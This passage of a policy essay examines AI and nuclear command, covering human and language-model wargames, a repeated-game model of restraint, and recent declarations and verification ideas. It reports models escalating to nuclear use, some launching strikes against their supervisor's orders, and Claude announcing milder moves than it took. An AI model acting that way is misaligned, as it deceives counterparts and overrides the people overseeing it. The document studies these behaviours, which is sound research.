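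The vulnerability also led many teams to automate launch authority or give it to lower-level commanders, so that they could still retaliate. This effect may matter more for the arms-race world. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on their NC3, even if the attack was not nuclear. Another wanted to stress "dead hand orders" to deter the neighbour. These players chose automation because they feared for their own command system, without any race to adopt new technology. Schneider and colleagues don't say exactly how many teams did so. The players also risked nothing by this choice, because nobody played out the plans and no automated system could fire by mistake.

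The game involved cyber weapons and no AI. Its exploit was a deliberate worst case, since a single attack could disable a real command system only if the system was highly centralised and had few backups. AI that could find every mobile launcher would offer a similar temptation, but the game didn't test that analogy. Of the players, 71 per cent were American and only 16 per cent had nuclear expertise, although many were senior professionals from other fields.

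### A rival whose AI is unknown

In the arms-race world, governments keep their rivals uncertain about how much they have automated. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, comes closest to testing whether this is dangerous. In early 2023, CSIS recruited 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, to play a state whose nuclear-armed rival was threatening one of its allies. Some players received intelligence on how much AI the rival used, while others knew only that it had some. The rival followed a script whatever the players did, moving from political pressure to a limited strike and finally to widespread conventional attacks and a nuclear threat.

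On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. They mixed diplomacy, economic pressure and military force in similar ways, applied similar amounts of pressure, attacked similar parts of the rival's military network, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The exception was the last round, when players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes and those who didn't chose a more aggressive but still non-nuclear attack. The players who didn't know argued that a stronger conventional response would make up for their lack of information.

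This suggests that ambiguity provokes more than it deters, but the evidence is weak. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If they were independent and AI knowledge affected none of them, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one would look significant. Players in each group also discussed the crisis in the same room, so one persuasive person could have influenced several choices.

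The absence of other differences is also weak evidence. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other would have chosen a risky option, a standard test with about 14 players in each group would fail to detect the difference more often than not. CSIS nevertheless concludes that AI poses no risks on its own. The exercises couldn't show this, because the rival had AI in both groups and no AI system actually did anything. CSIS wants further games that include a rival without AI.

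Uncertainty made the teams in Schneider's game more cautious and the players in CSIS's game more aggressive, but they were uncertain about different things. A team that isn't sure its own weapons will fire has reason to avoid a nuclear exchange, whereas a team that doesn't know how quickly its rival can respond may want to destroy the rival's forces while it can. Secrecy about AI could therefore make a government feel safer while making its rival more dangerous.

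In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by contrast, autonomous systems took part in a conventional conflict, and players could adjust how much the systems did by themselves. Players used more autonomous settings to signal resolve, much as Schneider's teams hoped a "dead hand" would deter an attack. The speed of these systems then led to unintended escalation.

RAND's result doesn't necessarily contradict CSIS's finding of little difference. CSIS's players had time to talk before every move, so machine speed could not have affected them. RAND's result shows that unintended escalation of this kind can happen in a game, but not how often it would happen or whether slower systems would have prevented it.

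RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which is in tension with the players' use of autonomy as a signal. One possible explanation is that putting people in danger shows that a government cares about the outcome, while automation shows commitment by making it harder to back down. But a government can withdraw its troops more easily than it can stop a system that has already reacted.

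### From early models to Payne's nuclear crises

Language models can play many more games than officials have time for, and researchers began using them to play national leaders in 2024. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4, made military and foreign-policy decisions for imaginary nations. All five escalated significantly early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models took some.

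According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning ability didn't reduce the risk.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London went further by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play whole crises against each other. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

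On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 (450 for limited nuclear use, for example), which the models couldn't see. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead was large enough.

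| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Share of games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| All-out nuclear wars | None | 1, by choice | 2, both after accidents |
| Actions that matched the announced intention | 72% | 50% | 75% |

(The wins exclude the games that models played against themselves.)

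At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both did in 95 per cent of them. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. Rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes. For actions at 450 or higher, Payne gives this rate as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

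The figure for tactical use is probably too high. Payne counts every action valued at 450 or above as use, but two of the highest actions are only threats. One of them, valued at 850, is a threat against major cities with a demand for surrender. In one game, Claude's stated reason for choosing it was that it stopped short of nuclear use. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat without crossing the nuclear threshold, as states usually did. Even if none of those games included an actual strike, nuclear use would still have been very common.

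### Deadlines and false signals

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when a game had a deadline. Payne recorded the highest action it chose in each game, and the median was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. In the minerals scenario, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

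Some of the deadline effect in Payne's game may come from the way the game ended. A move on the final turn had no later consequences because the opponent had no turn left in which to retaliate. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon at a negotiating deadline would still have to face the enemy's response the next day.

The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. Games without a deadline concerned alliances or a shift in the balance of power. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models were told that their state or regime faced destruction, and in one of those, that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds would make a fairer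 comparison, but his list of the 21 games doesn't include them.

The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of shorter decision times, one of the main dangers in the arms-race world. A human leader with six minutes has less time to think than one with an hour, but GPT-5.2 could reason as long on its last turn as on its first, even though less of the game remained. An official deciding whether to approve a model should still take the result seriously. Whether the deadline or the story was responsible, tests in one group of scenarios would have given a badly misleading picture of how the model behaved in the other.

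Payne also reports deliberate deception. When Claude chose a mild action, it had announced it accurately 84 per cent of the time. When it chose a more aggressive one, it usually went further than it had announced, doing so 70 per cent of the time for actions between 200 and 500 and 60 per cent for those above 500. Its rivals could see this pattern in their records but didn't adapt to it.

Payne's paper leaves unclear how far the announcements could have misled anyone. One part describes them as a way for the two sides to communicate during a turn, but according to another, a model receives its rival's announcement only after both have acted. If the second account is right, a false announcement can't deceive the rival about the move it describes and can only build a reputation that is useful later. Claude's behaviour would fit that strategy, but the mismatch between its announcements and its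 moves doesn't prove it.

### How the rules favoured escalation

Payne's scoring gave the models a strong reason to escalate. A state lost territory if it made a concession while its rival did anything tougher, and avoiding war earned no points. Strategic threats also counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use a small one first. The models never saw these rules as numbers, but they saw the territorial balance after each turn and could learn what changed it.

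The rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, one side won after seven turns. GPT-5.2's restraint worked when its opponent was also restrained, but it lost to both other models in games without a deadline. These losses resemble Asymmetric Instability in the IST exercise. In both cases, the designers had decided that escalation would bring an advantage.

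All-out nuclear war happened three times, but two of those wars reflect Payne's assumptions about accidents more than the models' behaviour. Every nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming something more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a set of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them into an attack on cities. A lower accident rate might have meant one all-out war instead of three. Still, accidents are a realistic danger, and a model that escalates close to all-out war makes it more likely that an accident will start one.

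### People compared with models

The 95 per cent of Payne's games that saw nuclear use is hard to compare with the 9 per cent of Schneider's teams that used nuclear weapons, because each team made only one plan for the second crisis, while two models made about 31 choices between them in an average game of Payne's. If people had an independent 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each of 31 decisions, about 95 per cent of their games would also include nuclear use. This overstates what people would do, because those who have refused once would probably refuse again, but it shows how much the length of a game matters.

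Payne's figures also suggest that roughly 4 to 11 per cent of the models' individual choices were 450 or higher. He lists 28 such choices that were followed by another turn, and the final turns of the 21 games could have added at most 42 more, out of about 650 choices in all. This doesn't show that the models were as cautious as people, because Schneider's teams had already suffered an invasion when they made their plans, while the models' choices include quiet opening turns.

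In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave AI models and national security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China, which allowed a fair comparison. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers described the situation, and failed to allow for meaningful differences between opponents. Models may have since improved on the last point, because those Payne tested gave quite different and largely accurate descriptions of their rivals. They were still sometimes badly wrong. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real attack, then predicted another threat just before the attack came.

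Payne suggests that models may treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because the models lack the fear that restrains people. Schneider's players often wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war at almost any cost. Another explanation Payne offers is that human restraint might look stronger than it is because no great-power crisis has yet tested it hard enough.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute much of the escalation to training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, with far less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make deterrence credible, while officials usually express their doubts in private. Models trained on the public record therefore have few examples of that hesitation to learn from.

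This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because all three companies presumably trained their models on much of the same literature, yet GPT-5.2 was far more restrained than the others in games without a deadline. Payne suspects that later training, in which people rate a model's answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling escalation out. (Panda and Reddie attribute almost the opposite hypothesis to him, that such training encourages escalation.) Neither explanation is easy to check without access to the companies' training methods.

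Panda and Reddie object mainly that a game between models isn't really a wargame, because wargames exist to study human judgment. They are right that Payne's results can't predict how human leaders would behave. But a defence ministry that is thinking of giving officers a language model needs to know how the model itself reasons about escalation. Payne's results will also go out of date quickly, since the version of Claude he used dates from May 2025 and he expects newer models to behave differently.

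### Leaders, advisers and real stakes

Payne's models played heads of state, and their choices took effect at once. Governments say they want AI to advise people, so someone would have to accept a model's suggestion to escalate before it took effect. In one of Schneider's games, a team "overruled and impeached" the player leading it for wanting to use nuclear weapons. A team might also overrule a reckless AI adviser. Or it might come to rely on the adviser without noticing, as officers could in the human-controlled world. None of these experiments put people and a working AI adviser on the same team, so they can't show which is more likely.

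The method also affects the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used both a survey and a wargame called SIGNAL to study tailored nuclear weapons, which are designed for particular limited uses. These weapons seemed to make escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the wargame. Effects found in surveys on automated nuclear threats could also be weaker in a wargame. A real crisis might change the effect again, because people in a wargame know that nobody will die.

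The players' expertise is another reason to doubt the results. CSIS's players all had long experience but were very few, while Schneider's much larger group included students and people from private industry. A defence minister would have staff and classified intelligence, and would have known the other people in the room for years. More expert players would not necessarily be more cautious, since nuclear and cyber experts also used the exploit in Schneider's game.

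### A possible test of the two worlds

*Play to prevent*, from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, says that the IST exercise was "not specifically experimental" and calls for more wargames that measure how people and machines behave together under pressure. A direct test of the two worlds could combine the strengths of the existing games. Teams of experienced officials would play the same crisis with the same weapons and amount of time. Half the teams would have software that merges the warning data, ranks the options and updates the target list, while the other half would have human staff doing those jobs more slowly.

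The researchers would then split each half into teams that had an agreement with their rival on the use of AI and teams that had none. One of the four resulting groups would have little AI and no agreement, a combination missing from the IST exercise. Relations between the two states would otherwise be the same in every group.

The experiment should include both real and false alarms. Using only false alarms would reward teams for doing nothing, and people could look safer than software simply because they were slower. To study silent drift, the researchers should have the software be right in several rounds before it makes a serious mistake. They could record whether a team launched, asked for independent evidence or delegated authority, and how long it waited.

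Recruiting enough teams would be a problem. If 20 per cent of teams launched on a false alarm with AI and 10 per cent did so without it, the researchers would need about 400 teams, half with AI and half without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 2,000 people in teams of five. Schneider and her co-authors took two years to run 115 teams. Studying a more common outcome would take far fewer teams. If 60 per cent of teams without AI asked for independent evidence but only 35 per cent of those with it did, about 120 teams in total would be enough. Testing whether less AI helps more when there is no agreement would take about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size.

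Such a game would still set how much AI each team has, whereas governments choose how much to install. In a longer version, teams could add or remove software between rounds after seeing what their rival appeared to be doing. Players in both Schneider's and RAND's games chose more automation as they played, which is a reason to expect that some teams would start a race without being told to.

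## What could keep restraint in place

Governments that had agreed to keep AI out of critical nuclear functions would be tempted every year to add more automation, as the wargame players were. They also could not see inside their rivals' command centres, so the agreement would last only if a government that secretly broke it would lose more after being discovered than it had gained before.

### How long cheating can stay secret

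In the earlier payoff table for two states with an unproven AI tool, each got 3 if both held back and 1 if both deployed, while a state that deployed alone got 5. If they choose only once, both deploy. Suppose instead that they choose every year, and each promises to hold back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then to deploy permanently. Each also discounts future payoffs by a factor δ per year, so if δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today.

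Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − δ). A state that cheats for k years before its rival finds out gets 5 in each of those years and 1 in every later year, which adds up to (5 − 4δᵏ) ÷ (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays secret for six years and 30.9 if it stays secret for seven, so restraint holds if detection takes six years but not if it takes seven. The table gives the longest detection delay, in years, at which restraint holds under other assumptions.

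| Yearly payoff for secret deployment | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 3.5 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

A leader who expects to leave office soon may discount the future heavily, which makes even a short delay in detecting cheating dangerous. Restraint can survive longer delays if secret deployment is worth less. At a discount factor of 0.9, lowering its payoff from 5 to 3.5 raises the tolerable delay from 6 years to 15, even if detection does not improve.

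In practice, a rival could discover cheating at any time rather than on a fixed date. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, one in nine is enough to deter cheating at a discount factor of 0.9, even though cheating would then stay secret for nine years on average. Most of the deterrence comes from the possibility of discovery in the first year or two, because a government cares most about the near future. Random inspections have an advantage over scheduled ones for the same reason.

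Mistaken accusations also weaken the bargain. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and deploys in response, the bargain has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. Because restraint is less likely to last, the tolerable delay falls from six years to four.

The condition shows only that restraint can last. Joint deployment is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and two governments that expect each other to deploy will stay there. The calculation also leaves out the fear of being cheated, which may matter more to a defence ministry than any gain from cheating.

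Six years is not long for software in nuclear command systems. Satellites can photograph a new missile silo while builders are still digging it, but they can't show new software running on the same computers in the same bunker. A program that a state is allowed to use for maintenance might need little more than a new data feed to work on warning. The few people who know about the change hold security clearances and risk prison if they talk, and the software's influence may not show until a crisis. About four decades later, outsiders still dispute whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Silent drift is even harder to detect, because the government itself may not realise that it has broken its promise.

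Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) offers another reason for hope. It argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly, and that this pace matters more than the pace of AI itself. In the model, each year that a cheating state spends installing the tool before it gains anything adds a year to the tolerable delay. But a state can avoid this wait by testing the tool in advance, as the "quiet hedging strategies" in the IST scenario would allow. Hegseth's 30-day rule for new commercial models is also meant to speed up absorption.

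### What a rival can observe

Governments have several instruments for making restraint easier to trust. They differ mainly in what they let a rival see.

| Instrument | What a rival can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The words a leader has accepted in public | The systems themselves |
| Domestic law | The text, public budgets, hearings and court cases | Classified programmes and secret legal opinions |
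| Notification | That a test, exercise or upgrade is coming | Anything the government doesn't announce |
| Incident channel | How quickly and fully a government explains an odd event | Whether the explanation is true |
| Technical verification | The equipment that inspectors may examine | Equipment anywhere else |
| Longer decision times | Physical delays, such as warheads stored away from missiles | Plans for launching on warning |
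| Change of posture | The number, type and location of weapons | How a leader would use them |

A rival can count missiles or check where warheads are stored without trusting anyone's word, but with declarations and hotlines it has only statements to judge. Nearly everything governments have agreed on so far about AI and nuclear weapons is of this second kind.

### Promises about human control

| Date | Who | Key words |
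|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems |
| 19 October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin | "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" |
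| 20 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, according to the US treasury secretary | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" |

Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House account of the talks. The principle covers only that decision, so a government could let software interpret the warnings and rank the options without violating it. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised human control of all actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision.

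The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is also broader. It began as a Mexican draft. Its first paragraph, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), applies human control and oversight to the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". That would cover early warning and communications as well as the launch decision. It would also cover much of the work in which silent drift is most likely, although "oversight" is vague enough that a government could claim an inattentive supervisor provides it.

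The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft in autumn 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reports 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions. The second count is probably from the full Assembly's vote in December, though the briefing book prints it beside the committee draft.

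France, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against the draft, as did the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats said a companion resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed resolution 80/23 or abstained.

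These votes don't show that the nuclear states want machines to launch weapons. India did not support the resolution in 2025, yet News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India's representative told the UN in October 2026 that the country espoused the principle of human decision. Governments find it easy to renounce automatic launch, which few of them want, but are much more reluctant to give other countries a say in the rest of their command systems. The American and French votes are harder to excuse, since both governments had already promised human control of the informing stage in 2022.

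According to RSIS, the resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies on human control and calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures. The Assembly put the subject on the committee's agenda for 2026, but the outcome there is much less well documented than the 2025 vote. In any later vote, the most important change would be a nuclear-armed state moving from opposition to abstention or from abstention to support, because a majority of states without nuclear weapons, however large, does not constrain the states that have them.

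Other forums have achieved little. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) normally has a review conference every five years. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. In June, states held three days of informal discussions in Geneva on military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

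Separate UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons ended in November with a pledge to keep discussing rules for up to two years. About 100 countries wanted regulation, but Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. At a conference in December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine boycotted the conference.

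### The Shenzhen declaration

In November 2026 a more serious agreement briefly seemed possible. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post story of 11 November, reports that China, Russia and the United States were negotiating an agreement to control AI in the nuclear sphere. Their leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week. According to Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*, a source told the newspaper that working groups were discussing the use of AI in critical weapon systems and a joint statement against nuclear war.

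Only the statement against nuclear war seems to have survived. The "Declaration toward Peace" that Trump, Xi and Putin issued on 19 November has four points, which concern nuclear war and nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). None of them is about AI. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) goes through the text and lists the same subjects. The White House and the Chinese and Russian foreign ministries published versions that differ mainly in the order of the countries' names, so it is unlikely that any of them contains an AI clause.

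Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* conflicts with this, listing AI among the issues on which the leaders pledged closer cooperation. But it doesn't quote the pledge, and it lists trade and regional conflicts in the same sentence, so it is probably describing the conversations around the summit.

It is unclear why AI dropped out. Before the summit, Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* described Russia as cautious about formal limits on nuclear command systems because they might restrict its freedom of action. An American official later announced an understanding on military AI between Trump and Xi alone, which would fit that description. But the article relied on anonymous sources, and the three governments may never have been close to agreeing on a text.

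The nuclear part of the declaration has little substance. Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed its sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five NPT nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the declaration contains no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks. Putin said afterwards that it would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

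Its one new element is a promise to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", with no date set. That promise may still be valuable, because the United States broke off its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion, and China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting on arms control because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. If a three-way dialogue takes place, it would at least give the countries a place to raise the use of AI in warning and planning.

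On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version, in which no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Taken literally, only the first version covers a single armed drone. Both use "involved", which is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi accepted, because an officer who just retypes a machine's recommendation is still involved.

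Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. A leader who believes that the winner takes everything would put the payoff for secret deployment far above 5, and few agreements would hold at that payoff.

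### What American law adds

A statute is harder to abandon than a leader's promise. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The provision is not a ban and sets no penalties, and it mostly concerns how a decision is carried out. A 2023 bill would have denied funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

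In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills, one on human responsibility for defence systems and one on the armed forces' readiness for AI. They aim to preserve human judgment, accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Frudd reports that Congress had passed neither by late November. Officers can't overrule a warning system if nobody still knows how to read the raw data. The provision on skills addresses this kind of drift, which makes it the more original idea.

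Legislation would also bind Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive a Pentagon directive but not an act of Congress. Foreign governments could read the law and watch the public hearings, though they would learn much less from a classified annex. The United States would learn even less from a Chinese or Russian law, because neither country has an independent legislature that would expose a breach.

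### Notification and incident channels

Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. The agreement works partly because satellites detect launches anyway, so a missing notification is obvious and a timely one makes the launch less alarming. Notification of software upgrades could not be checked this way, because nothing would reveal that a government had installed a new warning classifier without telling the other.

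Governments could still notify each other of things that leave a trace, such as large command exercises or the replacement of a radar. They could also publish the results of "fail-safe" reviews, in which a nuclear state checks its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. The European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction* includes proposals for France and Britain to do this separately, together, or with the other nuclear powers. A rival couldn't verify a published review, but a detailed one is harder to fake than a sentence about human control. Governments have many proposals to draw on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), written for the US State Department two years before the scenario exercise, has a chapter of proposed confidence-building measures.

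The most concrete recent step came on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, when Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in names is minor, but it suggests that the two governments haven't settled what they are discussing, and a channel for incidents requires them to agree on what counts as one. The announcement leaves unclear whether nuclear command software is covered.

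In the repeated game, an incident channel helps by reducing mistaken accusations, though it does little to expose a government that cheats patiently. If one government's software misreads an exercise and moves forces in response, a call within minutes could persuade the other side that the movement is a fault and not a secret deployment or the start of an attack. This requires the caller to know what the software did, which is often difficult with machine learning, and the other side to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

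Communication channels could also spread the lessons of near misses. In the IST scenarios, governments restrain themselves because their own systems have frightened them. A government that learned about a rival's false alarm might choose restraint without having had a false alarm of its own. A military seems unlikely to disclose one during a crisis, but it might do so years later.

### Verifying software

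The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Hardware safeguards are the easiest to check. Pravda.ru, a Russian website, is not a strong source on technical matters, but its *Russia, China, and the US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* mentions several, including the physical isolation of launch systems and "data diodes", devices that let data flow in only one direction. An inspector could examine a diode without seeing the data that passes through it, and confirm that analytical software has no electronic path back into the launch network. A program would then be unable to send a launch order, though it could still mislead the person who gives one.

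Checking the software itself is harder but may still be possible. A state could give its rival a cryptographic fingerprint of an approved program, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter of the code. Years later, an inspector could compute the fingerprint of the program running at that point and compare the two without reading the code. The zero-knowledge proofs in the AI Stability Zone would show more, for example that a program never writes to the target list.

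These methods can verify only the computer that the host chooses to show, so they can't rule out a hidden one. Finding a hidden system takes inspections, and the repeated game can be used to estimate roughly how many. Suppose forbidden software is in one of the roughly 250 systems in American NC3, and inspectors choose systems at random and always recognise it. A one-in-nine chance of discovery then requires 28 inspections a year. If they recognise it only half the time, they need 56. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year of missiles, bombers and their bases. It expired in February 2026 without a successor.

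The main problem with inspections is that an inspector who understands a rival's command system well enough to certify it may also learn how to disable it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare in general because monitoring that reveals enough to catch cheats often also reveals enough to help an attacker. This problem is probably close to its worst for nuclear command software. In Schneider's wargame, every team that used nuclear weapons had a means of hacking its neighbour's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so inspections that revealed such weaknesses could lead to the nuclear use they were meant to prevent.

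Perry World House is more optimistic, partly because so much AI comes from private companies. The companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a classified programme. For example, two governments might agree that no model goes into a warning centre without passing a named public test for resistance to spoofing. Each could check that the test is demanding, but not that the other side ran it. The European Leadership Network proposed that officials negotiate on human control while outside experts work out practical ways to assure it. It also wanted a halt to the use of high-risk AI models until governments had agreed on a framework for judging the risks.

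### Buying time

A state can also make cheating less worthwhile, which may be the better option, judging by the table of delays. The value of a faster warning classifier depends on how quickly a leader has to decide. Software that saves four minutes might look indispensable to a country whose land-based missiles must launch within ten minutes or be destroyed in their silos, but it is a convenience for a country whose plans never require a launch before the first warheads land.

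Some of these changes are visible. Inspectors can see warheads in a storage bunker, and satellites may detect the lorries that would bring them back. India has sponsored UN resolutions since 1998 that call for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, and it has offered to make its no-first-use policy a multilateral legal commitment. A no-first-use pledge is only a declaration, but it is more believable when the country could not use its weapons quickly. Retiring vulnerable silo-based missiles would be the clearest signal, and it would remove most of the reason for launching on warning.

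The traditional objection to removing warheads from missiles is that a crisis would start a race to put them back. A government that did so as a precaution could appear to be preparing an attack, as can one that disperses its mobile launchers. The danger is smaller if the state also has nuclear-armed submarines that stay at sea, because their missiles don't need to be rearmed. Countries without such submarines may reasonably think that high alert is their only protection.

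The political climate is poor for restraint. Perry World House lists nuclear-armed states that are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. The United States is expanding its missile defences, France plans to enlarge its arsenal, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a great-power war. A country that plans for limited nuclear strikes during a conventional war needs up-to-date target data and quick decisions, both of which AI vendors offer.

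### When only one state holds back

If a government keeps AI out of warning, decision support and targeting while its rival installs AI in all three, it may or may not be weakened, depending on what its nuclear weapons are for.

If a state's nuclear forces exist to retaliate, it gives up very little by showing restraint. A rival's classifier may identify an incoming missile sooner, and its planning software may produce strike options in seconds, but neither makes a submarine at sea easier to find. The cautious state can take an hour to decide and still destroy the rival's cities. It also avoids the accidents that its own unproven software might cause. It remains exposed to the rival's false alarms, but copying the rival wouldn't reduce that danger and would probably increase it by giving the rival's commanders more reason to hurry.

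The argument against restraint is that it depends on the nuclear force staying secure. AI that tracks submarines or launchers could make the force vulnerable, and a state that had renounced AI altogether might not notice in time or know how to respond. However, most of the countermeasures lie outside nuclear command. A government can use machine learning to design decoys, quieten its submarines and defend its networks without changing its launch procedures. The argument therefore counts more against renouncing AI altogether than against keeping it out of nuclear command.

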